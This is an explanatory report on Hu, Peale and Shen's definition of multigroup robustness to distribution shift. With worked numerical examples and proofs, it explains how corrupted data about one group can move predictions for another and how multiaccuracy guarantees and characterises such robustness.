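# Multigroup robustness to distribution shift: how far predictions for each subgroup can move when the training distribution changes

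## Why can changing one group's data alter predictions for another?

A learning algorithm has multigroup robustness to distribution shift if, when its training data change, its average prediction for each group of people moves only about as far as that group's data did. Many standard algorithms lack this property, so faulty records about one group can change their predictions for another group whose records are unchanged. *Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) defines the property, along with a stronger version for cases where an adversary edits the training records directly.

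### The setting

The algorithm learns from examples, each a pair (x, y). The input x describes a person, for example by age, sex, education and region. The label y is the value to predict, either 0 or 1. In a public-health application, y might be 1 for people who have had a first vaccine dose. A predictor p assigns each input x a number from 0 to 1, an estimate of the probability that y is 1.

A learning algorithm takes a sample, which is a list of examples, and returns a predictor. Hu and colleagues consider deterministic algorithms, which always return the same predictor for the same sample. If such an algorithm returns two different predictors, the difference must come from the samples, not from randomness in the algorithm.

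The sample comes from a distribution D, which fixes how common each kind of person is and how often each kind has the label 1. The sample is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) if every example is a separate draw from D. Suppose an error in data collection causes the examples to come from an altered distribution D' instead. The algorithm would have produced p from a sample of D, but it produces another predictor p' from a sample of D'. The question is how far apart p and p' can be for a given group.

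A group C is a set of inputs, such as women, people over 65, or people without a degree. Someone chooses in advance a family of groups to protect, and these groups may overlap. A 70-year-old woman without a degree belongs to all three example groups and to any of their intersections that the family includes.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Most research on distribution shift concerns a model that learns from one distribution and is then used on another. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the training data 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for some months after August the model flags about that share. In January it flags 5%. Something has changed, and we can't tell how well the model still works without an assumption about what stayed the same.

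Two assumptions are standard. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays fixed. For example, the clinic sees different X-rays, but a patient with a given X-ray is as likely to have pneumonia as before. Under *label shift*, the frequency of the labels changes, but the distribution of inputs given the label stays fixed. Pneumonia might become more common, for instance, while pneumonia patients look the same as before. These assumptions conflict. If cough were the only input, an epidemic under label shift would raise the chance that a coughing patient has pneumonia, which covariate shift rules out.

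Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, calls covariate shift and label shift arguably the most popular specific assumptions about shift. Covariate shift is also called population drift, and label shift is also called prior probability shift or target shift. Some authors use the terms to compare groups with one another, while others use them to compare training with deployment. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use covariate shift across subgroups to mean that the distribution of inputs differs between groups but the relationship between inputs and outcomes is the same.

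Hu and colleagues use "label shift" in a nonstandard way, to mean the change between D and D' in the probability that a random person belongs to group C and has label 1. They do not assume that anything stays fixed. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population and half its members have label 1, so that its positive members are 10% of the population. Suppose the group then grows to 30% of the population, with no change in its internal make-up or in anyone's chance of a positive label. This is standard covariate shift, yet the probability that Hu and colleagues compare has risen from 10% to 15%. From here on, this report calls their quantity the *label term* and uses "label shift" only in its standard sense.

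### Bad data tend to sit in particular groups

Data problems are often concentrated in particular groups. In the spring of 2021, a survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination, and by May it overestimated first-dose uptake among US adults by 17 percentage points. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) report in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* that people with at most a high-school education made up 39% of US adults but 21% of the survey's weighted sample in late March, and that Black adults made up 12% of the population but 6% of the sample. They note that this underrepresentation doesn't account for all of the survey's errors. Despite the survey's size, its April estimate of uptake was about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

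When one group doesn't respond, the other groups' shares of the data grow, because shares must add up to 100%. The effect of wrong answers can be more confined to one group. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports on a survey of 11,114 people who had signed up online. Of all respondents, 7% answered "yes" to at least ten of fifteen yes/no questions, which hardly any honest person would do. The figure was 10% among those who gave their age as 18 to 29 and 13% among those who said they were Hispanic. Mercer warns against blaming these groups, because insincere respondents tend to claim membership in them, probably falsely in many cases. This makes little difference to a learning algorithm, because the bad rows carry the group's markers and are therefore recorded as part of the group.

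Hu and colleagues add the case of text from the internet, where some sources are less trustworthy or more toxic than others.

The usual theory of learning from bad data ignores which groups the bad data are in. In the typical setup of robust statistics, as Hu and colleagues describe it, someone modifies or hides a fraction of an otherwise i.i.d. dataset, and the goal is an error that is small relative to that fraction. This goal is sensible if the bad data could be anywhere, but it can leave a small group unprotected even when all the bad data lie outside it. Suppose that 2% of the data are bad, none of them from a certain group, and that a theorem limits the resulting extra error to 2 percentage points over the whole population. If the group makes up 2% of the population, every prediction for it could go from right to wrong and the theorem would still hold. In general, a bound of η over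 the whole population guarantees only a bound of η/s inside a group with share s of the population, whether or not the group's own data are bad.

The 2020 US census had a small net error overall but much larger errors for some groups. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022), the net undercount for the whole country was 0.24%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the census missed a net 4.99% of the Hispanic population, 3.30% of the Black population and 5.64% of Native Americans living on reservations, while it overcounted non-Hispanic White people by 1.64%. The parallel is loose, since overcounts cancel undercounts in a net figure and one bad record does not cancel another. Still, the census shows why someone who cares about a particular group would want a number for that group.

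### How eleven labels reverse a prediction

An example from Hu and colleagues shows an ordinary algorithm failing in a way that the usual guarantees don't rule out. The algorithm is *empirical risk minimisation*, the most common recipe in machine learning. It takes a fixed set of candidate predictors, counts the mistakes each one makes on the sample, and returns the candidate with the fewest. Suppose there are only two candidates, "always 0" and "always 1", and the labels split almost evenly.

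Suppose 5,010 people in a sample of 10,000 have label 1. We then change 11 of those labels to 0, all for people outside group C.

| Sample | Positive labels | Mistakes of "always 0" | Mistakes of "always 1" | Predictor returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,010 | 5,010 | 4,990 | always 1 |
| After 11 changes | 4,999 | 4,999 | 5,001 | always 0 |

Ten changes would have produced a tie, and the eleventh breaks it. Every prediction in C changes from 1 to 0, although no record in C has changed. If C has 1,000 members and 900 of them have label 1, the number of wrong predictions in C rises from 100 to 900.

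On the original labels, "always 0" makes 5,010 mistakes and "always 1" makes 4,990, so the switch adds only 20 mistakes in 10,000. The increase had to be small because each altered label changes any candidate's count of mistakes by at most one. The candidate chosen on the altered sample can therefore make at most 22 more mistakes on the original labels than the original choice. Empirical risk minimisation thus has a guarantee on total error in terms of the fraction of bad data, but it has no such guarantee for C.

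The example depends on a near-tie. If 60% of the labels were positive, reversing the predictions would take about a thousand changes in a sample of 10,000. If labels in the population are split exactly evenly, the number of positives in a sample of that size has a standard deviation of 50, so a few dozen changes will usually be enough, well under 1% of the data. The example's lead of 10 over an even split is therefore only somewhat closer than usual. The fraction of labels that must change shrinks as the sample grows. With a million examples, the standard deviation is 500, which is 0.05% of the sample.

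The small set of candidates matters too, because when there is only one choice to make for everybody, all groups share it. Richer models share less across groups, but they still share some. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) describes a case with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and predicts according to the sign of the total. One feature determines the label perfectly in both a majority and a minority group, but in opposite directions. The classifier has one weight for that feature, and the majority's data determine it, so the predictions for the minority are all wrong. Adding group membership as a feature doesn't help, because no linear classifier can beat 50% accuracy on both groups at once. Dwork and colleagues prove that for linear regression, linear separators and decision trees of limited size,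 the average loss of one shared model can exceed that of the best separate models by at least 1/4.

They were concerned with accuracy on clean data, but bad data in one group that changes the shared weight also changes predictions for the other group. Hu and colleagues saw this spillover in logistic regression and a small neural network on census records.

### One model per group, or one answer for everyone

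The obvious remedy is to fit a separate model to each group's data, which Pfohl and colleagues call stratified prediction. This works completely for a few groups that don't overlap. The model for group C is trained only on records from C, so changes to data outside C can't affect it.

If each group has its own model, a person in two groups has two models, which may disagree. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A third of the population is in group A only, a third is in both A and B, and a third is in B only, with positive-label rates of 1/2, 2/3 and 0 respectively. The only models allowed are "always 0" and "always 1". In A, 7/12 of labels are positive, compared with 1/3 in B, so the best model is "always 1" for A and "always 0" for B, and people in both groups get conflicting predictions.

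If a rule decides which group's model applies in the overlap, changing one group's data can again alter predictions for the other. Suppose A's model takes precedence. People in both groups then get a prediction of 1, people only in B get 0, and B's average prediction is 1/2. If enough people who are only in A are relabeled to lower their rate of positives from 1/2 to 0.3, the rate across all of A falls to just over 48%. A's model then switches to predicting 0 for everyone in A, including the overlap, so B's average prediction drops from 1/2 to 0 even though no record in B has changed. Giving B's model precedence would expose A's predictions to changes in the data of people only in B in the same way.

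One could instead divide the population into non-overlapping cells, one for each combination of attributes, and fit a separate predictor to each. Changing one cell's data would then not affect predictions for another, but many cells would have too little data. Ten yes/no attributes make 1,024 cells, so a sample of 10,000 has an average of about ten people per cell, and a rate near one half estimated from ten people has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Twenty attributes make over a million cells, nearly all of them empty. Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Shaky Prepend*, note that the number of candidate groups can be enormous when it includes all intersections of sensitive attributes, and that group-specific predictors have high variance. *Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification* (2018) likewise warns that minority groups' small samples make overfitting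 more likely.

When a group has little data, Dwork and colleagues use transfer learning, which lets the group's model also learn from other groups' data. This helps accuracy, but flaws in the other groups' data can then affect the group's predictions. Dwork and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how far to subdivide groups, and that some jurisdictions forbid using a different classification method for a protected group in tasks such as hiring. Hu and colleagues reject separate models for reasons of efficiency and because such models may lose predictive power that the full dataset could provide.

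Stability alone is trivial to achieve. An algorithm that ignores its sample and returns 0.5 for everyone never changes a prediction, however the data change and however many groups overlap. But it also returns 0.5 for a group in which 90% of people have label 1. Hu and colleagues therefore look for an efficient algorithm that is stable in every group and also satisfies an *agnostic learning* guarantee, meaning that its predictor performs about as well as the best one in some benchmark set, even if nothing in that set describes the data well.

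## What exactly does the definition promise?

Definition 4.2 in Hu and colleagues states the property for a change of distribution. It has four parameters: a family of groups, a sample size n, a slack ε greater than 0, and a failure probability δ between 0 and 1. Let D and D' be any two distributions over inputs and labels, where the set of possible inputs is finite. Take a sample S of n independent draws from D, and a separate sample S' of n independent draws from D'. The deterministic learning algorithm returns p for S and p' for S'. The algorithm is *multigroup robust to distribution shift* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every group C in the family satisfies

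> |∑ D(x)·(p(x) − p'(x))| ≤ |D(C, 1) − D'(C, 1)| + ∑ |D(x) − D'(x)| + ε

Here D(x) is the probability of input x under D, and D(C, 1) is the probability that a random person drawn from D belongs to C and has label 1. Both sums run over the inputs x in C. The terms on the right are, in order, the label term, the covariate term, and the slack.

The left side is the average change in predictions over the whole population, with everyone outside C counted as zero. If C makes up 30% of the population and every prediction in C rises by 0.2, the left side is 0.06. Rises and falls within C cancel before we take the absolute value, so the left side can be small even when individual predictions change a lot. The weights D(x) come from the clean distribution, not the altered one.

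### Who chooses what, and when

The definition fixes the parameters before the distributions, so one sample size must be enough for every pair D and D'. Hu and colleagues allow any shift between D and D' and let the bound grow with it, whereas guarantees against distribution shift often assume that the two distributions lie within some fixed distance of each other.

The distributions in turn come before the samples. Whoever picks D' may know D and the algorithm, but can't react to the examples that happen to be in S. (A sample adversary, who edits the examples after seeing them, needs a separate definition.)

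The probability 1 − δ applies to all groups at once. With 1,000 groups and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs under Definition 4.2 have no violation of the bound in any group. If each group separately had a 5% chance of violating the bound, we would expect 50 violations per run.

The definition also covers the case where D' equals D. The label and covariate terms are then zero, so two samples from the same distribution must lead to nearly the same average prediction on every group. Empirical risk minimisation with the candidates "always 0" and "always 1" fails this requirement even without bad data. If the labels in the population split evenly, two samples of 10,000 have opposite majorities about half the time, and then every prediction differs by 1. The algorithm violates the definition for any δ below about one half if some group's share of the population exceeds ε.

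### The label term and the covariate term

The label term is a net change. Suppose C makes up 30% of the population, half women and half men, and 40% of each have label 1. In the altered data, the rate rises to 60% for the women and falls to 20% for the men. The overall rate for C is still 40%, so its label term is zero, and the average prediction on C can move by at most the slack. If the women in C are also a group in the family, their own label term is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.

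A net measure makes the guarantee stronger, because a smaller right side leaves less room for predictions to move. Hu and colleagues compare their two terms with an older result about classifiers trained on one distribution and applied to another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) shows that the error of such a classifier grows by at most the sum of two quantities. One is the L1 distance between the input distributions, which is the covariate term when C is everybody. The other is the average absolute difference between the two labelling functions, which give the probability of label 1 for each input. In the example with women and men, if nothing outside C changes, that average difference is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, although the net change for C is zero.

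The covariate term adds up, over all inputs in C, how much more or less common each one has become. Suppose C makes up 10% of the population under both D and D', but its members are all of type A under D and all of type B under D'. Everyone of either type has label 1. The label term is zero, because positive members of C make up 10% of the population under both distributions. But S' contains nobody of type A, so p' may predict anything for them. If p predicts 1 for type A and p' predicts 0, the left side is 0.1. No algorithm can learn type A's labels from S', so the definition needs the covariate term, which is 0.2 here, to allow for this difference.

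### When everything outside the group changes

Suppose every input in C keeps its probability and its rate of positive labels, while the data outside C change in any way. Both terms are then zero for C, so only the slack ε remains. With ε = 0.01, the population-weighted average on C may move by at most 0.01.

Empirical risk minimisation with the same two candidates violates this limit. If changes outside C lower the share of positive labels from 52% to 48%, a sample of 10,000 drawn before the change and one drawn after it almost always have opposite majorities, so every prediction in C changes from 1 to 0. If C is 10% of the population, the left side is 0.1, which is ten times the slack.

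Every input in C can keep its probability only if C's share of the data stays the same, so changes outside C can break this condition. Suppose C makes up 20% of the population and half its members have label 1. If a random half of the people outside C don't answer a survey, C's share of the data rises from 20% to a third, though nothing about its members has changed. The label term is 1/6 − 1/10, or about 0.067, and the covariate term is 1/3 − 1/5, or about 0.133, for a total of 0.2. C's weighted average could never move by more than 0.2 anyway, because C has only 20% of the population, so the definition gives no guarantee for C.

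The bound is much too loose here. An algorithm that gets the average label on C right would give C an average prediction of 0.5 both times, since the mix of people in C doesn't change. The definition protects a group better from false answers outside the group than from missing ones.

### When the group's labels change

Suppose C makes up 30% of the population, and its positive rate rises from 0.4 to 0.5 while the inputs stay the same. Positive members of C then rise from 12% to 15% of the population, so the label term is 0.03. The covariate term is zero, so the bound is 0.03 + ε.

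Dividing by 0.3 gives the change per member of C. The average prediction within C may change by at most 0.1 + ε/0.3, which is about 0.133 when ε = 0.01. The 0.1 equals the change in the group's positive rate, so the predictions may follow the labels.

The definition limits how far the average prediction in C can move, but not in which direction. If the average was 0.4 on clean data, it may rise to 0.533, fall to 0.267, or stay at 0.4, even though the labels went up. The definition also treats a real rise in positive labels the same as a data-entry error. If the extra positives are errors, the algorithm may learn them, because the definition only protects C from errors in data from people outside C.

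### When the group's mix changes

The two terms can overlap. Suppose C consists of two cells, one where everyone has label 1 and one where everyone has label 0. Under D, the positive cell has 20% of the population and the negative cell has 10%. Under D', these shares are reversed, and nothing changes outside C. This is covariate shift in the standard sense, because the labels within each cell stay the same.

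Positive members of C fall from 0.2 to 0.1 of the population, so the label term is 0.1. The positive cell loses 0.1 and the negative cell gains 0.1, so the covariate term is 0.2. The bound is 0.3 + ε. C makes up 0.3 of the population, so the bound again doesn't rule anything out.

How far predictions actually move depends on the algorithm. The table compares three ways of predicting on C, each of which has the correct average on C under the distribution it was learned from. All averages in the table use the weights of D.

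| Predictions on C | Weighted average of p | Weighted average of p' | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value for all of C: 2/3, then 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bayes-optimal: 1 for the positive cell, 0 for the negative cell, both times | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| As above for p, but p' gives 0 to the positive cell and 0.5 to the negative cell | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The *Bayes-optimal* predictor gives every input its true probability of label 1. Under covariate shift those probabilities don't change, so neither does the predictor. A predictor with a single value for all of C has to change with the average, so it moves by 0.1. The last row is contrived, because p' ranks the two cells the wrong way round, but it shows the largest change possible when both predictors have exactly the right average, which is still only half the bound.

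The bound is so loose because it counts the positive cell's loss of 0.1 twice. The loss enters the label term because it lowers the number of positives in C, and it enters the covariate term because it changes the mix of inputs. The negative cell's gain accounts for the remaining 0.1.

The distance defined by Ben-David and colleagues doesn't have this double count. Its term for the difference between labelling functions is zero under pure covariate shift, so the total here is just the L1 distance, 0.2. That is less than Hu and colleagues' distance, 0.3, although they write that the older distance is an upper bound on theirs, since their label term compares means. The bound does hold when only labels change, as in the example with women and men.

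### A tighter covariate term

The covariate term can be smaller than the one in Definition 4.2. The derivation below is this report's own.

Hu and colleagues use the covariate term at a single step of their proof. They need to limit how much the weighted average of one fixed predictor, p', changes when the weights change from D to D'. That change is

> ∑ (D'(x) − D(x))·p'(x)

with the sum over the inputs in C. Their proof replaces each difference by its absolute value and each p'(x) by 1, and the result is the covariate term.

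But gains and losses in probability push this sum in opposite directions. Let G be the total probability gained by the inputs in C that became more common, and L the total lost by those that became less common. Because p'(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is at most G, reached when p' is 1 on every input that gained and 0 on every input that lost, and at least −L, reached in the opposite case. Its absolute value is therefore at most the larger of G and L, whereas the covariate term is G + L.

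The saving depends on the group's total share:

- If C's share stays the same, then G = L and the new term is half the old one. For the two cells above it is 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the whole bound falls from 0.3 to 0.2 plus slack. Per member, that is two thirds plus slack, so the bound now excludes something.
- If every input in C gains, or every input loses, nothing improves. This is what happens when people outside C fail to answer the survey.

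When C is the whole population, gains equal losses because probabilities add up to 1. Shantanam (2010), in lecture notes on Markov chains, proves that each is then half the L1 distance. This half is called the *total variation distance*.

In general, no smaller function of G and L would bound how far the predictions can move. In the example where type B replaces type A, G and L are both 0.1, the label term is zero, and the predictions move by exactly 0.1.

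Definition 4.2 allows the larger bound, so an algorithm could satisfy the definition and still exceed the tighter one. The tighter bound does hold for every algorithm covered by Hu and colleagues' proof, because the proof uses nothing else from the covariate term.

One could also use the sum for the particular p' that the algorithm returned, instead of the worst case. This is more practical because the L1 distance is very hard to measure. Ben-David and colleagues point out that finite samples of arbitrary distributions don't give an accurate estimate of it. Suppose each input consists of twenty yes/no attributes, and all of the roughly one million combinations are equally likely. Two samples of 10,000 from this distribution share only about a hundred inputs, so the L1 distance between the samples is about 1.98 out of a maximum of 2, though the true distance is zero. By contrast, a sample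 of that size estimates the weighted average of a fixed p' on C to within about half a percentage point.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) also measures the shift in inputs for a fixed predictor, in a setting with labeled training data and unlabeled test data. It compares how often the predictor disagrees with the members of a benchmark class under each distribution. This measure needs no labels, and the sample size needed to estimate it depends on the complexity of the class, not on the number of possible inputs. The disadvantage of any such measure is that it is available only after the algorithm returns its predictor.

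### From the population to the member

If C has share s under D, dividing both sides of the definition by s gives

> |average of p in C − average of p' in C| ≤ (label term + covariate term + ε) / s

where both averages are over the members of C under D.

After this division, the label and covariate terms are no larger for small groups, because they shrink with the group. If the positive rate rises from 0.4 to 0.5 in a group with 2% of the population, the label term is 0.002, and dividing by 0.02 gives 0.1, just as for the group with 30%. But the slack is the same for every group, so its effect per member grows as the group gets smaller.

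| Group's share of the population | Change per member that a slack of 0.01 allows |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 |
| 30% | 0.033 |
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 2% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1 |

The average prediction for a group with 2% of the population could therefore go from 0.2 to 0.7 with no change to the group's data. A group whose share is no larger than ε gets no protection, since every algorithm satisfies the bound for it. Limiting the slack to 0.05 per member in the 2% group requires ε = 0.001.

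Hu and colleagues saw the same effect in census records from Louisiana, where Asian residents make up about 2% of the data. They divide a group's error by the size of the whole test set, so the error for this group looks small whatever the predictor outputs. They continued with four larger groups.

Papers on *multicalibration*, a stricter condition on a predictor's averages within groups, usually deal with the problem by setting a minimum group size. The main theorem of *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) assumes that each group contains at least a fraction γ of the inputs. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) likewise covers only groups with a share of at least γ, and the sample size it requires grows in proportion to 1/γ so that each group has enough members in the sample. Definition 4.2 has no minimum size, so it also covers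 small groups, but its promise for them is weak unless ε is very small.

### Averaging under the altered distribution

The weights on the left side could come from D' instead of D. The same bound would hold. Definition 4.2 applies to any two distributions, so we may swap their roles, and the right side stays the same because it contains only absolute differences. Any algorithm that satisfies the definition therefore also satisfies

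> |∑ D'(x)·(p(x) − p'(x))| ≤ label term + covariate term + ε

for every group, with probability at least 1 − δ. Both versions hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

However, the two versions compare predictions on different people. When type B replaces type A, the weights of D compare p and p' on type A, which is missing from the training data for p', while the weights of D' compare them on type B, which is missing from the training data for p. Which weights to use depends on why the data changed. If the survey was faulty, the real population still follows D, so the weights of D are the right ones. This fits the cases that motivate Hu and colleagues. If the population itself has changed, the predictor will serve people who follow D', so the weights of D' are more relevant.

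The conversion to a per-member bound also changes, because the divisor is now C's share under D'. Suppose C grows from 30% to 40% of the population while its makeup stays the same, with half its members labeled positive. The label term is 0.05 and the covariate term is 0.1. Ignoring the slack, the allowed change per member is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 under D and 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 under D'.

If the altered data contain nobody from C, neither version limits how far predictions for C can move. Under D' the left side is zero whatever the predictions are. Under D the covariate term alone equals C's share, so the definition allows every prediction in the group to change from 0 to 1.

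## Why is being right on average in every group enough, and is it necessary?

An algorithm that gets the average label right in every group is robust to distribution shift in the sense of Definition 4.2, even though the definition doesn't mention accuracy. Conversely, a robust algorithm that gets the average label right over the whole population also gets it right in every group.

### Multiaccuracy

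A predictor is *multiaccurate* for a family of groups if, in every group, its average prediction is close to the average label. To make this exact, take a predictor p, a distribution D and a group C, and define the *signed group error*

> err(p, D) = D(C, 1) − ∑ D(x)·p(x)

where the sum runs over the inputs in C. This is the average of y − p(x) over the whole population, with everyone outside C counted as zero. It is positive if the predictions in C are too low on average, and negative if they are too high. The predictor is multiaccurate on D with error ε if err(p, D) lies between −ε and ε for every group in the family.

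Suppose C makes up 30% of the population and 40% of its members have label 1, so D(C, 1) is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If the average prediction within C is 0.35, the sum is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 and the signed group error is 0.015. This error is acceptable for ε = 0.02 but not for ε = 0.01.

A learning algorithm is multiaccurate with error ε and failure probability δ if, for every distribution D, training on n independent draws from D produces a predictor that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is multiaccurate on D with error ε.

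The Bayes-optimal predictor is right on average in every group, so a multiaccurate predictor always exists, however much the groups overlap. In the example from Ardeshir and colleagues, the best constant models for groups A and B conflicted, but at least two predictors have the right average in both groups. One gives 1/2 to people only in A, 2/3 to people in both groups and 0 to people only in B. The other gives these people 2/3, 1/2 and 1/6, respectively. If someone relabels many people who are only in A, B's average label is still 1/3, so a multiaccurate predictor learned from the altered data must still average about 1/3 on B. With a separate model for each group, the same relabeling could change B's average prediction.

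Multiaccuracy began as a standard of fairness. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues called it "multi-AE", for accuracy in expectation on many sets, and treated it as a first step towards multicalibration. They averaged each group's error over the group's members. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, used the present name and averaged over the whole population instead. They wanted to repair existing classifiers, such as commercial systems that identified gender from photographs much less accurately for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Their groups could be all combinations of four features, for instance race, gender and two others. They explained that the family can't include every possible group because the predictor would then have to match every individual label, which no one can learn from a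 small sample.

The mathematics of multiaccuracy is older than the fairness literature. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) points out that multiaccuracy is exactly a notion of indistinguishability that Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan studied in 2009. In their setting, a simple function replaces a complicated one, and no test from a chosen class can distinguish the two. For multiaccuracy, the complicated function gives the true probabilities, the simple function is the predictor, and each test compares their averages on one group.

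### From multiaccuracy to robustness

Suppose p is multiaccurate on the clean distribution D, and p' is multiaccurate on the altered distribution D', both with error ε. Lemmas 5.3 and 5.4 in Hu and colleagues show that p and p' then have similar averages on every group.

Fix a group C. We add and subtract the average of p' on C under D in the expression for err(p, D). The labels cancel, which leaves

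> ∑ D(x)·(p'(x) − p(x)) = err(p, D) − err(p', D)

The left side is the quantity that Definition 4.2 limits. On the right, err(p, D) is small by assumption. But err(p', D) need not be, because p' comes from data drawn from D'. What we do know is that err(p', D') is small, so we subtract it and add it back:

> ∑ D(x)·(p'(x) − p(x)) = [err(p, D) − err(p', D')] + [err(p', D') − err(p', D)]

Each error in the first bracket is at most ε in absolute value, so that bracket contributes at most 2ε. This gives Lemma 5.3:

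> |∑ D(x)·(p(x) − p'(x))| ≤ |err(p', D) − err(p', D')| + 2ε

The remaining difference concerns a single predictor, p', under two distributions. Writing out both errors gives

> err(p', D) − err(p', D') = [D(C, 1) − D'(C, 1)] + ∑ (D'(x) − D(x))·p'(x)

The absolute value of the bracket is the label term. As before, the sum is at most the covariate term because p'(x) lies between 0 and 1. The total is therefore at most the label term plus the covariate term plus 2ε, which is the bound in Definition 4.2 with a slack of 2ε.

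The algorithm fails to return a multiaccurate predictor with probability at most δ on the clean sample and at most δ on the altered one, so the probability that it fails on at least one of them is at most 2δ (a *union bound*). A multiaccurate learning algorithm with error ε and failure probability δ is therefore multigroup robust to distribution shift with slack 2ε and failure probability 2δ (Lemma 5.4). For example, ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.025 are enough for a slack of 0.01 with 95% confidence.

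The slack has to cover the errors of both predictors because the errors add up when they point in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the group makes up 30% of the population and its positive rate rises from 0.4 to 0.5, so its weighted average label rises from 0.12 to 0.15. If the weighted average prediction is slightly too low under p, at 0.116, and slightly too high under p', at 0.155, it moves by 0.039, of which 0.03 comes from the change in labels and 0.009 from the two errors.

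This argument doesn't use data from outside C, so it holds however badly those data are corrupted. It also holds however p and p' were found. One could be a logistic regression and the other a neural network from a different supplier, and their averages on C would still have to agree this closely.

### A model trained on altered data

Definition 4.2 compares p' with p, the predictor that clean data would have produced, but someone who has only the altered data never sees p. A more practical question is how biased p' will be on the real population, which still follows D.

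The last equation answers this directly. It expresses err(p', D) as err(p', D') plus the two changes inside C, so

> |err(p', D)| ≤ label term + covariate term + ε

for every group. There is one ε here instead of two, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, because only p' has to be multiaccurate.

For example, suppose women under 30 make up 10% of the population, and a data-entry error changes a tenth of their labels from 0 to 1. No inputs change, and ε is 0.005.

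| Group | Share of population | Label term | Largest bias | Largest bias per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People over 65 | 20% | 0 | 0.005 | 2.5 percentage points |
| All women | 50% | 0.01 | 0.015 | 3 percentage points |
| Women under 30 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.015 | 15 percentage points |

The error affects the group of all women only through its younger members, and the effect is smaller because the group is larger. People over 65 are unaffected apart from the slack.

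Some bias is unavoidable for women under 30, because a multiaccurate model reproduces the averages in its training data even when they are wrong. Since no inputs changed, err(p', D) is within 0.005 of −0.01, so the model must overestimate their rate of positive labels by 5 to 15 percentage points.

The bound limits a group's average bias but not how many individual predictions are wrong. Multiaccuracy can also limit the number of wrong predictions, as Blanc (2026) shows in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*. Suppose the true label is 1 for members of C and 0 for everyone else, and an adversary who knows this rule changes the labels of a fraction η of the population. A learner that must predict a fixed 0 or 1 for each input can't in general guarantee an error below 2η against the original rule, but one that predicts 1 with probability p(x) can get close to η.

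The reason is a short calculation. With labels of 0 and 1, the rate at which the random predictions differ from the rule exceeds the rate at which the altered labels differ from it by exactly

> 2 × (signed error on C) − (signed error on the whole population)

with both errors measured on the altered distribution. If p is multiaccurate there, and the family includes both C and the whole population, this is at most 3ε. The altered labels differ from the rule at rate η, so the predictions differ from it at a rate of at most η + 3ε. Blanc proves that the implication also runs the other way, so that multiaccuracy is equivalent to this kind of optimal error. Unlike the bound on bias, however, the fraction η counts bad labels anywhere in the population, so it offers little protection to a small group.

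Stavropoulos finds a similar benefit for classifiers trained on one distribution and tested on another. For a classifier with nearly the lowest training error in some class, a standard bound on test error adds three quantities: that lowest training error, a measure of the shift in inputs, and the lowest sum of training and test error that any single classifier in the class achieves. If the classifier is multiaccurate instead, a small ε replaces the first quantity. The third remains, and it generally can't be estimated without labels from the test distribution.

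### From robustness back to multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy is sufficient for robustness, and Hu and colleagues show that it is also necessary for algorithms that meet one weak condition. Their published proof is for a sample adversary, but a simpler version of the same argument works for a shift adversary.

The condition is *accuracy in expectation*. An algorithm satisfies it with error e₂ if, for any distribution D, its average prediction over the whole population is within e₂ of the average label, with probability at least 1 − δ₂. Its predictions may be badly wrong for particular groups, as long as the errors cancel overall. Suppose the algorithm is also multigroup robust to distribution shift, with slack e₁ and failure probability δ₁.

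Let D be any distribution, and let D₀ and D₁ be distributions with the same inputs in the same proportions as D, but with every label equal to 0 under D₀ and 1 under D₁. Let p, p₀ and p₁ be the predictors the algorithm returns for samples from D, D₀ and D₁.

Because the predictions are accurate in expectation, p₀ averages at most e₂ over the whole population. Predictions are never negative, so no group can contribute more than the total, and the weighted average of p₀ on every group C is also at most e₂. Similarly, p₁ falls short of 1 by at most e₂ in total, so its weighted average on C is at least D(C) − e₂, where D(C) is C's share of the population.

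Now we apply robustness to D and D₀. Their inputs are the same, so the covariate term is zero. The label term is D(C, 1), because D₀ has no positive labels. The average of p on C can therefore exceed that of p₀ by at most D(C, 1) + e₁, which gives

> ∑ D(x)·p(x) ≤ D(C, 1) + e₁ + e₂

Between D and D₁, the label term is D(C) − D(C, 1), the share of the population that is in C and has label 0. The average of p can be lower than that of p₁ by at most this amount plus e₁, so

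> ∑ D(x)·p(x) ≥ D(C) − e₂ − (D(C) − D(C, 1)) − e₁ = D(C, 1) − e₁ − e₂

Together, the two inequalities imply that p is multiaccurate with error e₁ + e₂. The argument uses robustness twice and accuracy in expectation twice, so it fails with probability at most 2δ₁ + 2δ₂.

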